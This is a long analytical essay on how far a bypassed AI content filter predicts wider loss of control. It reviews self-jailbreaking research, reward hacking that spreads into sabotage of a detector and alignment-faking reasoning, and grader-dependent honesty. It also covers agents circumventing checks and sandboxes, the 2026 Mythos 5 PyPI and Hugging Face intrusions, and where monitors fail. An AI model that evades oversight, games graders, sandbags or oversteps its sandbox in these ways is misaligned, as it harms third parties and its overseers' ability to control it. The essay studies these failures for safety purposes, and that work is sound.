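Yong and Bach repaired s1.1-7B by retraining it from its base model, adding only 50 examples of careful reasoning about safety to the 1,000 reasoning problems. The new model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and did no worse on tests of mathematics and science. It still produced self-jailbreaking sentences in about 37% of the cases where its final answer was safe. Someone monitoring only the chain of thought would therefore have mistaken many proper refusals for failures.

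### A second study, and newer models

In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied the same effect in the full DeepSeek-R1, a distilled version of it and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. They split each chain of thought into three parts, in which the model identifies the risk, analyses it and decides how to respond. This let them distinguish unsafe answers where the model had missed the risk from those where it had identified the risk and later disregarded it. The second kind made up nearly 80% of the unsafe answers in their main analysis, and 93.7% of those from DeepSeek-R1.

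These percentages are well above Yong and Bach's 20% to 60%, but the two studies measured different things. Mao and colleagues took their 2,000 requests from WildJailbreak, a benchmark of jailbreak resistance, so a user's trick could have contributed to the failure. They also defined self-jailbreaking more broadly, including cases where the model decided that it could answer as long as it added a warning. Those made up more than half of their self-jailbreak cases. Without them, self-jailbreaking would account for about 40% of DeepSeek-R1's unsafe answers, which is within Yong and Bach's range, though this may be a coincidence because the requests were so different.

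A model that attaches a warning to its answer does not seem to be trying to evade a rule. Mao and colleagues suggest that training may never have clearly taught these models when to withhold an answer altogether, which seems a more natural explanation.

To fix this, the researchers kept the part of the reasoning that notices the risk, rewrote the part that goes wrong, and trained the model on the corrected version. For the largest Qwen3 model, the share of unsafe answers on WildJailbreak fell from 35.2% to 3.2%. Its score on competition mathematics stayed at about 82%, while its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 65.7% to 62.4%. In a variant that left the faulty reasoning in place and added a correction at the end, it was important not to train the model to reproduce the faulty part. Training the smallest model to reproduce it raised the share of unsafe answers on WildJailbreak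 from 8% to 22.4%.

Both studies tested models from 2025, though it is easy to miss how old the evidence is. *Research on Models Engaging in Genie-Like Behavior* (Schneier, September 2026) introduced Yong and Bach's study as a "new paper", although it dates from October 2025. Schneier suggested that the core problem is that models learn from the average of humanity, "a pretty duplicitous species". This does not explain the main result very well, since the base models had also learned from human writing and almost always refused. Their behavior changed with the additional training on reasoning.

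*First Token Matters* (2026) treats self-jailbreaking as an example of how stronger reasoning can increase a model's potential for harm. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) examines Qwen and Llama models that had been deliberately retrained to comply. Those retrained by reinforcement learning carried out harmful instructions but, when asked, still rated the same requests as violations that a safe assistant should refuse. Those retrained by imitating examples largely lost this judgment. So whether a model still recognises harm after it stops refusing depends on how it was trained.

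These later results concern deliberate tampering, so they do not show how often an untampered 2026 model jailbreaks itself. We also should not apply Yong and Bach's rates to Fable 5 or Astra, whose developers train them specifically to refuse. The repair is easy, which is a reason to expect lower rates in such models, but only direct measurement could confirm this.

Self-jailbreaking takes so little skill that a model with 0.6 billion parameters can do it. A model that small would have no realistic chance of breaking out of a well-built sandbox. A model that self-jailbreaks complies too readily, which is a real fault, but it is still acting on the user's request. The defence that fails is the refusal training. Both teams measured the models' own output, so their rates do not show how many of the answers a separate filter would have stopped. Yong and Bach also found that self-jailbreaking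 sentences can jailbreak other models, so a second language model that reads the same reasoning is not automatically an independent check.

### An agent works round a check to finish its task

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI had an internal general-purpose model that could work unattended for very long periods. It had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company gave its staff limited, monitored access to this model and saw behaviour that its existing tests had not captured.

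The model bypassed an automated check on its output while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been given. It wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was circumventing the check. After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of the model, then restored limited access once it had rebuilt the safeguards.

In another incident, the model got around the sandbox itself. OpenAI was evaluating it on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The contest's instructions were to submit results to a public page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and the model followed those instead. The sandbox was supposed to block outside access, but after about an hour the model found a weakness in it and published the result. OpenAI quickly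 closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the new method, and several later record entries cite it. The leak did no obvious harm, but closing the submission could not undo it.

Here the model itself bypassed the controls, and no user had asked it to. It had to notice that a control was in the way, look for a weakness and keep trying until something worked. Both incidents are direct evidence of skill at defeating controls, which neither the Fable 5 jailbreaks nor the self-jailbreaking studies provide.

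The evidence about the model's disposition is less simple. In the contest, it had conflicting instructions and followed the wrong ones, which a confused but well-meaning assistant might also do. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training this model to remember them helped it stay within bounds for longer, so some of the unwanted behaviour may have come from forgetting. But forgetting cannot explain why the model got round the output check, because it wrote that it was doing so. It seems to have treated the check as another obstacle to a solution. OpenAI's account gives no sign that the model wanted freedom or influence for its own sake, but an agent that treats safeguards as obstacles could do damage without wanting either.

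The defence's weakness was that it judged actions one at a time. OpenAI points out that each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. But the company had kept access limited and was watching the model's work, which is how it found the problem.

Earlier OpenAI models usually stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction of this kind. According to OpenAI, in the contest they were less persistent and failed to find a weakness in the sandbox, so they gave up on publishing. Their record of staying inside may have owed as much to a lack of ability as to respect for the limits, and a developer who relied on that record would have had little warning before a more capable model arrived.

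## The inference from a bypassed filter to wider loss of control

OpenAI's long-running model got past an output check in one incident and a sandbox in another, so there is direct evidence of both failures. More often, people learn only that some filter failed and have to decide how worried to be about the other safety controls. They fear a *loss of control*, which OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, including when the model evades the controls of its developer or user.

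The argument from the filter to this wider failure has four steps:

1. A model got past a content filter.
2. This shows something general about the model or its safeguards.
3. The wider controls, such as sandboxes and monitors, depend on the same thing.
4. Those controls may therefore fail too.

The conclusion is only that wider loss of control may follow, which is hard to deny but not very informative. It is more useful to ask how much a bypassed filter raises the probability of that wider failure. The answer depends mostly on what "something general" means in step 2. It could mean a skill at beating safeguards, a disposition to treat restrictions as obstacles to the task, or a weakness that several safeguards share. The answer also depends on whether a user jailbroke the model, the model reasoned past its own refusal training, or an agent worked around a check.

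### Shared skill

A model that bypasses its content filter may be good at bypassing safeguards in general. The main objection is that getting past a text classifier and breaching a computer system take different skills. The right wording is enough to get past a classifier, but to escape a sandbox, a model has to find and exploit a flaw in the software or its configuration. Self-jailbreaking takes far less skill, since even very small models can do it.

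Still, one capable model may have both skills. Training that improves planning, reading code and learning from failed attempts should help a model get around many kinds of safeguard. The skills also overlap when the check is a computer program. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent evaluator, in which the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden set of tests. A model that can do this to a testing program has some of the skill it would need to get around a sandbox.

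This reply shows that a bypassed filter and a wider loss of control can occur together, but not that the first is a good sign of the second. If general capability explains both, developers can learn more by measuring hacking ability directly. Once OpenAI had measured Astra's hacking ability, for example, a jailbreak would have added little information. A jailbreak could even mislead developers, since a weak model may be easy to jailbreak but unable to escape any containment.

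OpenAI grades hacking and loss of control on separate scales, and none of the loss-of-control tiers mentions bypassing a content filter. In the lowest tier, a model deceives people only in narrow situations that strongly prompt it to. In the middle tier, it does complex work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, including by a monitor that reads its chain of thought. In the highest tier, monitoring can no longer reliably determine whether the model is evading human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, apart from the risks of AI improving itself.

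### Shared disposition

The argument from disposition is that a model willing to work round one restriction will probably be willing to work round others. Willingness matters because a model could have the skill to leave a sandbox and never try.

A user's jailbreak, however, is weak evidence of what a model would do unprompted, because the user supplies both the aim and the method. A model that complies too readily with a clever user might comply just as readily with a developer who tells it to stay in its sandbox. The same objection applies to most self-jailbreaking, since the request still comes from the user.

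The objection is much weaker when an agent bypasses a check on its own initiative to finish a task. Nobody suggested the bypass, so it is some evidence of how the model treats obstacles. Whether the habit extends to other restrictions has to be tested, and researchers have done this mainly by studying a related habit, cheating during training.

In reinforcement learning, a *grader*, usually a program or another model, scores what a model does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. *Reward hacking* is getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, such as by tampering with the tests instead of fixing the program. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes this from *reward-seeking*, in which a model reasons about what would score well and acts accordingly. For example, a model steering a boat in a video game learned to spin in circles for points. This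 was reward hacking but not reward-seeking, because the model had no concept of reward. A model can also be reward-seeking without reward hacking if it leaves the tests alone only because it expects a grader to catch it. Its good behaviour then depends on what it believes about the grader.

### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model extra documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks where the cheats worked.

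The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it began to behave badly on tests unrelated to cheating at programming. When the researchers asked it simple questions about its goals, about half of its responses included reasoning about how to appear to share its developers' aims while keeping different ones. It also cooperated with fictional attackers. When asked to help write a detector for reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

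The sabotage is the closest match to the argument from disposition, because the model had learned to defeat one kind of check and then damaged a different safeguard, even though its training had never rewarded that.

MacDiarmid and colleagues found three remedies. The first is to prevent the cheating itself. The second is to make safety training more varied, because training on ordinary chats made the model behave well in chats but left much of the misbehaviour in agent tasks. The third, *inoculation prompting*, is to tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated almost all the time, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%.

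Two models can defeat the same check equally often and differ greatly in what else they do. A model that cheats with permission seems to learn something narrower than one that cheats when it takes cheating to be against the rules. Inferring a model's disposition from a bypass therefore requires knowing how the model came to treat the check as something it could bypass, which outsiders rarely know.

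The spread from cheating to other misbehaviour is also less reliable than the original result suggests. When researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models, the models consistently learned to cheat, but only some became misaligned in other ways. In another experiment, Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b learned to cheat on a varied set of coding tasks through reinforcement learning, without documents describing the cheats. Both then cheated more on new coding tasks, and gpt-oss-120b often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. But they scored close to zero on the six tests of broader misbehaviour that Anthropic had used, except that Kimi sometimes interfered with a monitor, which it had also done before the training.

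The models in that experiment seem to have learned a collection of tricks. In unfamiliar tasks, they often tried the first exploit they generated and stopped if it failed, which is much less persistent than a determined search for a way out of a sandbox. The training may have been too short or too focused on programming to produce anything broader.

Qi, Wright and colleagues trained an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8 on a large, varied set of real reward hacks. The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, behaved as though a high score on the current task was its final aim. It also carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, which the original snapshot never did. They conclude that reward hacking is a plausible cause of the misalignment behind Claude's real intrusions in 2026. Because the evidence includes attacks on computer systems, it is more relevant to containment than a questionnaire about a model's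 goals. However, the researchers deliberately trained Hacker-Opus on far more cheating than a developer would knowingly allow, so the experiment shows that such training can produce this behaviour but doesn't measure how often ordinary training does.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes similarly mixed behaviour in current models. These models routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as hardcoding the answers to test cases or playing down problems, but their misalignment is still "somewhat incoherent". An incoherent model might defeat one check today and comply with a similar one tomorrow, so a single observation would be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

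### Whose wishes a model follows

A well-intentioned model and one that pursues a good score are hard to tell apart, because both behave well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI distinguished the two by changing a model's beliefs about its grader.

They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing a world in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority prefers the opposite. The other authority might be users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, European law. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Then they gave both copies the same tasks. For a harmless feature f, such as using double quotation marks in code, they measured

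Δ = logit R(grader wants f, other authority does not) − logit R(other authority wants f, grader does not).

R is the share of programs with the feature, and logit R is ln(R / (1 − R)), which makes changes comparable when R is close to 0 or 1. If Δ is positive, the model follows the grader. Before relying on this measure, the researchers tested it on models they had trained to please a known authority. It identified the correct authority on short Python tasks.

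They then applied it to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Its choices changed comparatively little when the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities.

In a second test, which involved a moral choice, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could complete its task only by breaking that promise. A late stage of the model broke it 87% of the time when, according to the documents, the grader rewarded task completion and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. With the preferences reversed, it broke the promise 9% of the time. At an earlier stage the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

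The 87% was close to the late model's rate before it saw any documents, so the documents did not teach it to break promises. But the belief that the grader rewarded honesty nearly stopped it from breaking them. Its honesty had come to depend heavily on its beliefs about what would score well.

Højmark and colleagues treat a monitor in everyday use as a kind of grader. A reward-seeking model might therefore stay in its sandbox when it expects a monitor to object to its leaving, and try to leave otherwise. If such a model bypasses a filter, that may mean only that it did not think that filter counted as a grader. A clean record under close observation would also be weak evidence about how the model behaves unobserved.

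The same team measured a version of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to reward-hack. It shifted towards the grader's preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Training to reward-hack was therefore associated with a stronger general tendency to follow the grader's preferences, at least on coding tasks.

These results come from particular models on particular tasks, and the o3 stages were not the product that OpenAI released. In December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training, but did not find it. Olmo 3 presumably had much less reinforcement learning than o3, which might explain the difference, but the effect might also depend on details of o3's training that nobody outside OpenAI can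 examine.

### Why training might favour a general habit

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for describing which behaviours reinforcement learning spreads. It breaks down a change in how often a model shows a trait into the training pressures that caused it. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

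Intuitively, a model that trains on only a few tasks can learn a separate trick for each one. If it trains on thousands of different tasks, it practises each trick less, but a habit like working out what the grader rewards can help on nearly all of them. *Physics of RL* reached a similar hypothesis earlier with a toy model, in which enough variety in training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant even if it is very rare at the start.

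How common a behaviour is before training also matters, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which borrows an equation from population genetics. The equation uses the behaviour's log-odds, L = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of attempts that show it. L rises faster the more the behaviour's rewards exceed those of the alternatives. If training added 3 to L (an invented figure), a behaviour that began at 1% would reach about 17%, while one that began at 10% would reach about 69%.

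The report's related equation for reward predicted the gains from 318 training runs fairly well, with a correlation of 0.79. Its developers could also predict how changing the reward would suppress misbehaviour. If this holds more widely, developers could check before training whether a model already sometimes works round restrictions and whether their tasks reward this. These checks would give better evidence of a general habit than waiting for a filter to fail.

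However, different kinds of bad behaviour do not necessarily rise together. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, compared the scores of OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on a large set of alignment tests, including tests of deception, reward hacking and factual accuracy. The average correlation between two tests was only 0.107 (a correlation of 1 would mean that they ranked the models identically). This is higher than chance would produce, but a model's rank on one test is a poor guide to its rank on another.

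However, their main experiment shows that good behaviour can spread. They used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness and caution in 5% of a model's training data. This model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 separate alignment tests, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. In another version, the data used to reward these traits covered only health, and the model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of reward hacking and deception.

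These two findings are compatible. Strong, deliberate training can change many behaviours at once, while a company's released models differ in too many small ways for one test result to predict another. A filter bypass is like a single test result, so without other evidence it should change our estimate of the model's general disposition only as much as that test justifies.

### How much one bypass should change the estimate

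We can work this out for an imaginary population of models. All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that 10% of models have a general habit of working round restrictions. In a test where a filter blocks the easiest way to finish a task, these models bypass it half the time. The other 90% of models do so 5% of the time, perhaps because they misread an instruction. If a model bypasses the filter in one such test, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it has the habit:

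P(habit | bypass) = (0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.050 / 0.095 ≈ 0.53.

A single bypass raises the probability that a model has the habit from 10% to about 53%. In a group of 1,000 models, 50 of the 100 with the habit would bypass the filter, as would 45 of the 900 without the habit, so 50 of the 95 models that bypass it would have the habit.

The estimate rises so much because a model with the habit is ten times as likely to bypass its filter. A user's jailbreak is much weaker evidence of the habit. If a skilled attacker succeeded against 60% of the models with the habit and 50% of the others, the same calculation would raise the probability from 10% to only about 12%.

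The number of tests also matters. In 50 tests, about 92% of models without the habit would bypass the filter at least once, so learning only that a model had done so would raise the estimate by less than one percentage point. Exactly one bypass in 50 tests would be strong evidence against the habit, because a model with the habit should bypass the filter about 25 times. Reports of a single bypass rarely include the number of times the model respected the same restriction.

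The 53% is also not the probability that the model will escape from its sandbox, which depends on its skill and opportunities too. Suppose that models with the habit would escape from a particular sandbox in 4% of tasks, and other models never would. Observing the bypass then raises the estimated risk of escape per task from 0.4% to about 2.1%. A developer should take this fivefold increase seriously, but the model would still stay inside in nearly 98% of tasks. If the sandbox has no connection to the outside, the risk that the model's code will contact an outside machine stays at zero, however strong the habit.

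### Shared weakness in the defences

Even a model with no unusual skill or bad habit could get past several safeguards if they share a fault. This version of the argument is about the defences, so a bypass by a human user can be as informative as one by the model.

The obvious objection is that some controls, such as the absence of a network connection, do not depend on a person or program judging text. A filter's mistakes provide very little evidence about whether those controls would fail.

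But containment also includes monitors, and a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can be misled. If a filter and a monitor are both language models with similar training, the same innocent-sounding explanation may mislead both, whether or not the model that wrote it meant to deceive.

The reasoning may also become unreadable. Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studies how models' chains of thought can fill up with odd, apparently nonsensical language during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers. Koller proves that this training, unlike training on examples, allows the drift to grow without limit, and that developers cannot restrict it without restricting the expected reward. In experiments, the drift arose when models learned to solve kinds of problems that the original model could not. The monitor may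 therefore become less reliable as the model becomes more capable.

In other cases the written reasoning is clear but leaves out something important. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic, using a detector that reads activations, found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of the training episodes it sampled, even though neither the task nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. They also cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers. The model deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A monitor that looked only at the submitted work might have missed this, although the model's reasoning revealed it.

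Anthropic says that improving monitoring and reducing reward hacking both become harder as models advance. If so, models could become more prone to reward hacking while monitors miss more of what they do.

Even a hard barrier can depend on judgment elsewhere in the system. Suppose an agent starts without network access but can request it, and a monitor decides whether to approve each request. The barrier then works only if the monitor refuses the requests it should. People and configuration settings can also cause different kinds of controls to fail together. Anthropic's "internal use" flag switched off both blocking and logging for the contractors' conversations, without a model having to evade either control.

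This dependence can matter more than the failure rate of each safeguard. Take another set of invented numbers. Among cases where an agent attempts something harmful, a filter fails in 5% and a sandbox fails in 2%. If the failures are independent,

P(both fail) = 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001,

or 0.1%, which is one case in 1,000. Now suppose that the two have a common weakness, and the sandbox fails in 20% of the cases where the filter does. Then

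P(both fail) = 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01,

or 1%, ten times as many. Over 100 separate attempts, the chance that both fail together at least once rises from about 10% to 63%, if each attempt is independent of the others.

Neither safeguard has to be worse overall for this to happen. The sandbox can still fail in 2% of all cases, as long as it fails in only about 1% of those where the filter works. A developer who tested the filter and the sandbox separately would therefore measure the same 5% and 2% in both situations. To tell the two situations apart, the developer has to run the same attempts through both safeguards and count how often both fail. This takes many attempts, because even at the higher rate both would fail in only about ten of every 1,000.

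The result would also help the developer decide what to fix. Halving the filter's failures would reduce joint failures from 1% to 0.5%, provided that the sandbox still failed in 20% of the remaining filter failures. Removing the common weakness would reduce joint failures to 0.1%, even if the filter failed as often as before.

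## What the incidents of 2026 show

The incidents of 2026 cannot provide real values for these joint failure rates, because testers had switched off or weakened the content filters before the models started. In the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each reported that models in cybersecurity tests had attacked real systems or real people. The testers wanted to measure the models' full capabilities, which working filters would have hidden.

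A successful jailbreak would also leave a model with no effective filter, so the incidents are still evidence of what a capable model may do in that state. Containment differed in each case. Anthropic's models had internet access by mistake, AISI deliberately gave its models access, and OpenAI's models were supposed to have none but found a way to get it.

### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents and found three, which it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August, while collecting transcripts for the evaluator METR, Anthropic staff realised that the search had missed some runs with internet access. They found a fourth incident, from January, among those runs.

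They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. In its September assessment, Anthropic reports that this search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, although the July search had already shown that a very large review can miss a case.

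All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside partner, Irregular. In these exercises, a model has to break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve secret information, the "flag". The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. The prompts did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack. The cyber classifiers were off, as is standard in such tests, but the models kept their ordinary safety training.

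Anthropic is most concerned about the incident in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that check new packages for malware. One company leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to get into that company's live database.

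In four runs, Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target, which had almost the same name. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded user data and deleted an account. An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target machine when the exercise automatically shut it down. While searching for it, the model broke into an unrelated organisation's system, but stopped after recognising the name of a real company.

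The fourth case involved an early version of Opus 4.6, which accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so did not work. It tried seven more times during the run. Between attempts, it broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's private information.

No content filter was running on these models, so they did not bypass one. They also did not have to break out of a sandbox, because containment had failed before they started.

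### From "operational failure" to biased reasoning

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model during a test). The models had been wrongly told that they had no internet access, so they mistook real systems for part of the exercise. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to both operational security and the models' behaviour. In September, the company said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what the models wrote.

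It now identifies two faults in the models. One is *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other is *recklessness*, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm.

Researchers tested for biased reasoning by taking the results Mythos 5 had received from its tools and showing them one at a time to fresh copies of the model. The copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised new evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. In 72% it attributed the evidence to the simulation, and in the rest it did not address whether the evidence was real.

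This comparison probably exaggerates the bias. The researchers asked the fresh copies directly whether the evidence was real, while the original had been told in its prompt that there was no internet access, which gave it a legitimate reason to suspect a simulation.

In a second experiment, whose results are harder to explain away, the researchers replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, and edited what it saw. When they added signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged that it might be real more often, rising from about 11% of replays to 88%. It still took actions outside the exercise about 45% of the time, as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet reliably stopped it from publishing the package there. Even then, in 22% of replays, it looked for a simulated place to publish it.

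Reminding Mythos 5 to stay within the systems named in its task helped only briefly. It stopped in 90% of replays immediately after the reminder, but in only 40% once it had taken three more turns. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model's own recent activity outweighs the instruction. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and internal-model incidents.

Whether Mythos 5 was being dishonest is less clear. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. But the model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when the researchers described the answer as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. The researchers also used a tool that translates a model's activations into ordinary language. For 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 had called the environment simulated, the tool's output suggested that it was real. Anthropic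 treats this as weak evidence because the tool's translations are sometimes made up.

Opus 4.7 had a different problem. When researchers paused its run and asked, it said the company was real 89% of the time, but it also said it had permission to access the system 75% of the time. In the replays, it acted against the real site about 69% of the time. A notice on the site forbidding access reduced this to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining activity was just reading. A direct prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. A prompt that named the permitted systems might well have prevented this incident.

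The internal model's decision to stop was also less reassuring than it seemed in July, when Anthropic cited it as a reason for cautious optimism. When researchers replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When they gave it a way to end an impossible task without penalty, it always used that option within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The model seems to have been willing to stop, but it rarely did so without an approved way out.

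Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, whose models caused the incidents. The company has signed an agreement for METR to conduct an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and staff. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a separate METR review, relies only on the company's August risk report. Anthropic could veto its publication but redacted nothing.

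### How newer models behave

The four incidents involved seven runs, too few to estimate how common the behaviour is. Anthropic therefore built simulated exercises in which the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. It counted how often each model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person, planting a backdoor or breaking into a third party's system. Out of 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so in 82%, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

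These figures are not estimates of how often the models would cause harm in ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the task was impossible to complete within the rules. In every harmful run, the model also wrote, correctly, that something about the situation was fake. In about a quarter of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 accepted that the infrastructure was real but believed the people it dealt with were bots or actors. Acting on such a belief is safe only if the model can reliably tell a simulation from reality, and in the real incidents Mythos 5 and the internal model could not.

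Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked a model to carry out a cyberattack. But it also tested ordinary software and data tasks that models could complete only by crossing a sandbox boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the model most likely to try, but in its own tests the older Sonnet 4.6 tried more often, in 70% of runs. The behaviour therefore also occurs outside hacking exercises, and it predates the most capable models.

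Biased reasoning does not fully explain why Mythos 5 did so badly either. In a separate test scored from 1 to 10, where lower is better, Mythos 5 averaged about 4. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged less than 2, but several older models scored worse than Mythos 5. Anthropic found no single root cause, though it now thinks leaving some alignment training out of Mythos 5 was a mistake.

### What the missing safeguards would have caught

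Anthropic ran several of its safeguards, including Fable 5's cyber classifiers, over the transcripts of the first three incidents. *Auto mode*, a Claude Code feature, checks each proposed action before the agent takes it. The offline monitor reads transcripts afterwards.

| Model in the incident | Fable 5's cyber classifiers | Auto mode | Offline monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Would have blocked it | Would have denied 66% of actions | Flagged about 1% of actions |
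| Opus 4.7 | Would have blocked it | Would have denied 55% of actions | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | Would have blocked it | Would have denied 7% of actions | Flagged the incident, but only because the model wrote about the harm |

The classifiers flagged every transcript within the first 7,000 tokens, while processing the instructions, probably because these described a hacking exercise. They would have stopped a properly isolated test just as quickly, so testers turn them off. A fairer measure is whether they would have detected the attack from the models' actions alone. A single flag is enough to end a session, and they flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, including many before the model had reached the internet.

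A content filter can prevent harm even after containment has failed. In these cases, the filter would have prevented harm because the models were doing what it was trained to detect.

Auto mode would probably have stopped two of the three incidents. In replays, when auto mode blocked Mythos 5, the model often tried a similar action and was blocked again. Anthropic saw only simple attempts to get around the blocks, but did not run enough tests to measure how often such attempts would succeed. The internal model's attack looked much like a normal exercise, which auto mode is instructed to allow.

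The offline monitor would have missed the most serious incident because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated and the actions as causing no real harm. When researchers removed the reasoning, leaving only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. In the internal model's case, the actions and results raised no alarm, and the monitor detected the harm only because the model had described it in its reasoning. Always hiding the reasoning would therefore help the monitor catch incidents like the first but cause it to miss incidents like the second.

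Anthropic says that the blocking monitors it recently developed to detect sandbox escapes reliably catch all of this behaviour while a model is running. This is encouraging, but new kinds of incident would be a harder test.

### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

OpenAI's incident is the clearest case of models defeating containment. In July 2026, the company was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit software flaws. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026), OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking requests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company had not applied the safety classifiers and other protections it uses in its products.

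The agents worked in sandboxes meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other, but they could use an internal service that supplied software packages. OpenAI had tested this arrangement, but the agents found previously unknown flaws in the service and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, was mainly responsible.

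Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says customer data and its products were unaffected.

OpenAI asked outside researchers to investigate the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, was under contract with METR.

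Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had worked out how to produce the right answers anyway, but thought an automatic scorer would check their methods. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the break-in did not help them.

The agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task. Even so, of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. Some refused, including one that wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." Misunderstanding the situation therefore explains much less here than in the Claude incidents. Many of these agents knowingly went beyond their task, partly because they thought the results would help their peers.

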